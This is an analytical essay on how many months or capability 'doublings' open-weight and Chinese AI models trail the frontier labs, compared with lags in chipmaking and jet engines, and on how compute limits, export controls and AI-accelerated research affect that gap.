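By the usual measures, followers in AI are close behind the leading labs. This is to be expected, because know-how reaches them through papers, job moves, downloads and copied answers. In November 2026 the best open-weight model, from Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic had reached about two months earlier. By comparison, SMIC took about five years to match one of TSMC's chip processes, and China's first large airliner engine will probably win approval more than ten years after the engine it is meant to replace.

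These figures are hard to compare because AI changes much more in a year than engines do. Even within AI, the lag ranges from about five weeks to ten months, depending on the test.

### Counting the days

The simplest way to measure the lag is to compare release dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between the day an open-weight model's parameters became public and the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

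Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score as high. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, and the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag counted this way grows daily until a follower releases something better, so a figure from release day makes the follower look closer than it usually is.

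Lags measured on release day show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

All these figures look backward: they give the age of the level that followers have just reached, not the time they will need to reach today's best. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated the second figure by extending the trend of Chinese models. It forecast that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, although the backward-looking lag was then only about five months. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has since overtaken Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about as highly as Mythos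 Preview. That took seven months, so the 11-month forecast looks too long, at least on this index.

### One model, several lags

Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on another Artificial Analysis index, the Intelligence Index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 was strong. The ECI estimates one ability score for each model and a difficulty for each test, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Kimi K3 did worse on the ECI partly because of hard mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. scaling01 calculated the ECI score from preliminary results, so the exact figures may have changed.

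Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models have been behind by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January 2026. In October 2025, it had put the average gap at three months and about 7 points.

Followers are further behind in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Earlier in the year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a slightly shorter lag for cyber skills. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

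AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests the followers had narrowed the gap. But it warned that the followers might not repeat the large jumps the leaders made in April 2026.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers train on questions like those in the public tests, deliberately or not. But testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions from leaking, and faults in the hosting could also lower the scores. On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

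### Models that nobody outside can use

These lags are all measured from when the leader releases a model, but the leader's own staff have had it for longer. After OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it took 218 days to release it, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. 105 days later, the public got Fable 5, a close relative that may be a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview.

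If Anthropic also held back Fable 5.1 for 105 days, Moonshot was really 169 days, or about five and a half months, behind when it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot must have had its own model for some time before publishing it, which reduces the lag. scaling01 thinks American labs test more thoroughly for safety, and that this could add about a month to the true lag.

### From months to generations

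The evaluator METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It counts length as the time a skilled person needs. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Dividing a lag by 3.6 months turns it into doublings:

| Comparison | Lag | Doublings | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of |
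| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Average on the ECI | 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Cyber skills | 6–7 months | 1.7–1.9 | 3–4 |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 2.2–2.8 | 5–7 |

The conversion assumes that a model with the same overall score as an older one can also handle tasks of the same length, which may understate how far followers lag. METR estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. That was roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier, while Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag at the time was three months.

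The doubling time seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error would affect leaders and followers alike.

A doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are ten-fold increases.

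Progress has also sped up. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 196 days over the whole record. At 131 days per doubling, the three-month lag that Epoch AI reported for October 2025 was 0.7 of a doubling. At the newer rate, its four-month lag is 1.1 doublings. The lag therefore grew by a third in months but by more than half in doublings.

### The same sums for chips and engines

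SMIC's N+3 came about five years after TSMC's N6, the process it matches in density. TSMC introduced its 7 nm process in 2018, 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm at the end of 2022 and 2 nm at the end of 2025, or about one generation every two and a half years. At that rate, a five-year lag is two generations. Counting the processes TSMC has introduced since 7 nm gives three (5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm), because N6 was a late refinement of 7 nm.

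For engines, the lag is still a forecast. European and American regulators approved the Leap-1C in December 2016, and according to one report, China's CJ-1000A should win approval in 2027 or 2028, 10 to 12 years later. However, the Leap-1C carried its first C919 passengers only in May 2023, because the aircraft was late. If the CJ-1000A enters service between 2028 and 2030, it will be five to seven years behind the Leap-1C in carrying passengers.

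Engine generations last much longer than chip generations. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with the CFM56 engine, which the Leap began replacing on new aircraft in 2016. That generation lasted about 28 years, so a lag of 10 to 12 years is about 0.4 of a generation.

| Follower and leader | Lag in time | One generation | Lag in generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 3.6 months (a doubling) | 0.6 |
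| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 51 days (between releases) | 1.3 |
| N+3 and N6 | About 5 years | About 2.5 years | 2–3 |
| CJ-1000A and Leap-1C | 10–12 years, expected | About 28 years | 0.4 |

(The 51 days is the average time between new models from OpenAI and Anthropic since late 2025, by Cloutier and colleagues' count.)

Measured in years, AI followers are by far the closest to the leaders and engine makers are the furthest behind. Measured in generations, engine makers are the closest and SMIC is the furthest behind, but a generation is not an equal step in each industry. SMIC's N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A, so if a chip generation meant a doubling of density, SMIC would be only about 0.7 of a generation behind, close to Moonshot's 0.6. The engine figure also assumes that the CJ-1000A will perform and last as well as a Leap.

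Measuring the lag in time shows roughly how long a follower took to match the leader. If the leaders stopped today, Moonshot might catch up in months, while China's engine makers would still need years of testing. Counting the lag in generations shows how outdated the follower's product is when it arrives. An airline can make money with an engine that is ten years behind, but few programmers would pay much for an AI model that is two years behind.

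### Ten times the compute

The leading American labs have far more computing power than at least some of their followers. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. Labs use compute for experiments, larger training runs and serving customers, so a lab with little of it has to do less of all three.

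Suppose a leading lab's compute triples every year. A lab with a tenth as much then has what the leader had about 2.1 years ago, since 3 to the power 2.1 is about 10. The measured lags are much shorter, so followers must be making up most of the difference in other ways. If published methods, better engineering and distillation together let this lab get five times as much out of each chip, it would have the equivalent of half the leader's compute and be about seven and a half months behind.

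Followers also need time to use what they learn. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1's score 64 days after that model's release, so it presumably either began work on Kimi K3.1 Pro before the release or reached the score by improving an existing model.

### Too few Chinese AI chips

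Chinese labs have bought, rented and in some cases smuggled Nvidia processors, but getting access in these ways is becoming harder. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for foreign data centres to supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. Existing services have a 90-day grace period. According to the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, Chinese companies had been planning or building training clusters abroad with almost 100,000 processors, mostly Nvidia B200s, and some have paused or changed those projects.

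Much of that demand will now turn to Chinese chips, which are already scarce. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, calls SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, report that fifteen chipmakers were competing for its 7 nm capacity by July. An analyst told Economic Observer that customers had taken nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that new production lines would not make much difference until the second half.

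SMIC can't expand quickly because some of its equipment takes more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). It has also slowed its engineering and research wafers so it can ship urgent orders. A busy fab usually learns faster, but SMIC is now so busy that it is giving up some of the experiments it needs to improve.

The analyst Lin Meibing considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) an even tighter bottleneck than SMIC's processes. Foreign memory makers have sold almost all their 2027 output of HBM3E to Nvidia and foreign cloud companies, so Chinese chip designers may have to rely more on CXMT.

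### Frontier-sized training on Chinese chips

Chinese chips can nevertheless support a very large training run. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible using a standard approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of calculations, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of training tokens. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and trained on 35 trillion tokens, which gives about 10²⁵ calculations. Meituan's description of the chips' memory suggests they are older Huawei processors or something similar. At 30% of their theoretical speed, 50,000 such chips could finish the run in about 33 days, including some allowance for breakdowns.

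Meituan also says the run never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, which would be better than the Abu Dhabi team's result. Meituan did not disclose how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures. LongCat performs about as well as the leading American labs' smaller, cheaper models.

The best Chinese labs still seem to use Nvidia chips for their most important runs. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors his company had about 16,000 Huawei processors, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham thinks that four-to-one ratio is fair for running models, but estimates that in training, one Nvidia GB300 matches eight to ten Huawei chips.

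A lag in chip manufacturing can delay a lab that already knows how to train a model. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 would take an estimated 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips (the plausible range is 33 to 146), compared with about five days on 50,000 GB300s. The extra 44 days are 0.4 of a METR doubling time.

Experiments add much more time. Suppose two labs have the same recipe and the same number of chips, and the final run takes a fifth of the project's compute. The whole project would then occupy the Huawei cluster for 245 days and the Nvidia cluster for 25, a difference of 220 days, or about two doublings. A Chinese lab could make up for slower chips by using eight to ten times as many, but SMIC and the memory makers would have to produce them.

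### Does training spread like software?

Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever" and that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. In their tests, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Open models later took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of agents. Measured against OpenAI's flagship at the time, the lag was 6 months.

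But the leaders also released models more often. OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases were 120 days apart on average in the reasoning era and 51 days apart in the agent era. Followers therefore took about 2.2 releases to catch up with o1-preview and 2.9 to catch up with Opus 4.5, so they lost ground by that measure. Measured in METR's doublings, the lag shrank from about 2.0 to 1.3, which is a reduction of a third instead of a half.

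Cloutier and colleagues also still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may beat it on their own tests. The lag on private benchmarks is nearly twice as long as the lag on public ones, but the two should be about equal if training spread just like ordinary software. Their case is strongest for the main ideas of each era, which several labs have reproduced within months.

### Is it a craft?

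Shawn Wang's argument about the skill of running very large clusters implies that training is partly a craft. Amazon's record offers some support for this. Amazon can buy almost any chip it wants, yet its best open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind, while Moonshot's was 64 days behind with much worse access to chips. Amazon's team may be less experienced, but it may also have started late or aimed for something other than the highest score. It is similarly unclear whether inexperience explains Samsung's troubles at 3 nm.

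LongCat is evidence against the craft view. If Meituan's account is accurate, a company best known for food delivery managed a training run on more than 50,000 chips that most of the world's engineers had never used, so the skill must be fairly easy to acquire or hire.

Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, saying this evidence could help other developers. But anything METR could write in a report is codified knowledge, so the redactions are better evidence of valuable secrets than of tacit knowledge.

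### Does the recipe spread while the machines stay put?

Epoch AI thinks compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that copying narrows a ten-fold gap but doesn't close it. In April 2026, it thought China was unlikely to catch up much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making more chips at home. It quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

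The shortage of Chinese chips fits this view, as does the small rise in Epoch AI's measured lag, from three months to four. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of only 64 days is evidence against it. Amazon's lag is also harder to explain this way, since a lack of compute can't be what held Amazon back. A better test will come in 2027, when the new limits on renting compute abroad will have affected a full round of Chinese models. If compute matters as much as Epoch AI thinks, the lag should grow even though Chinese researchers are reading the same papers.

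### When AI does the research

Epoch AI adds that the leaders can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. This may already be happening. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speed-up.

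If a follower is four months behind a leader that moves twice as fast, the lag grows to ten months after a year, because the follower covers in that year only what the leader covered in six months. In July scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year and Moonshot 13.8, a ratio of about 1.8. But that result depended on an estimated score for Mythos Preview. Without that model, Anthropic was gaining 18.1 points a year, only slightly more than Zhipu's 16.2.

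Followers can also use AI systems as researchers, and theirs are only a few months behind the leaders'. How much this helps them depends on whether the extra researchers need extra chips for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic roughly doubled its speed without being held back by a shortage of compute, which rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research. Davidson thinks compute could still become a limit later. If it does, Chinese labs would probably reach that limit first, because they have fewer chips both for running AI researchers and for testing their ideas.
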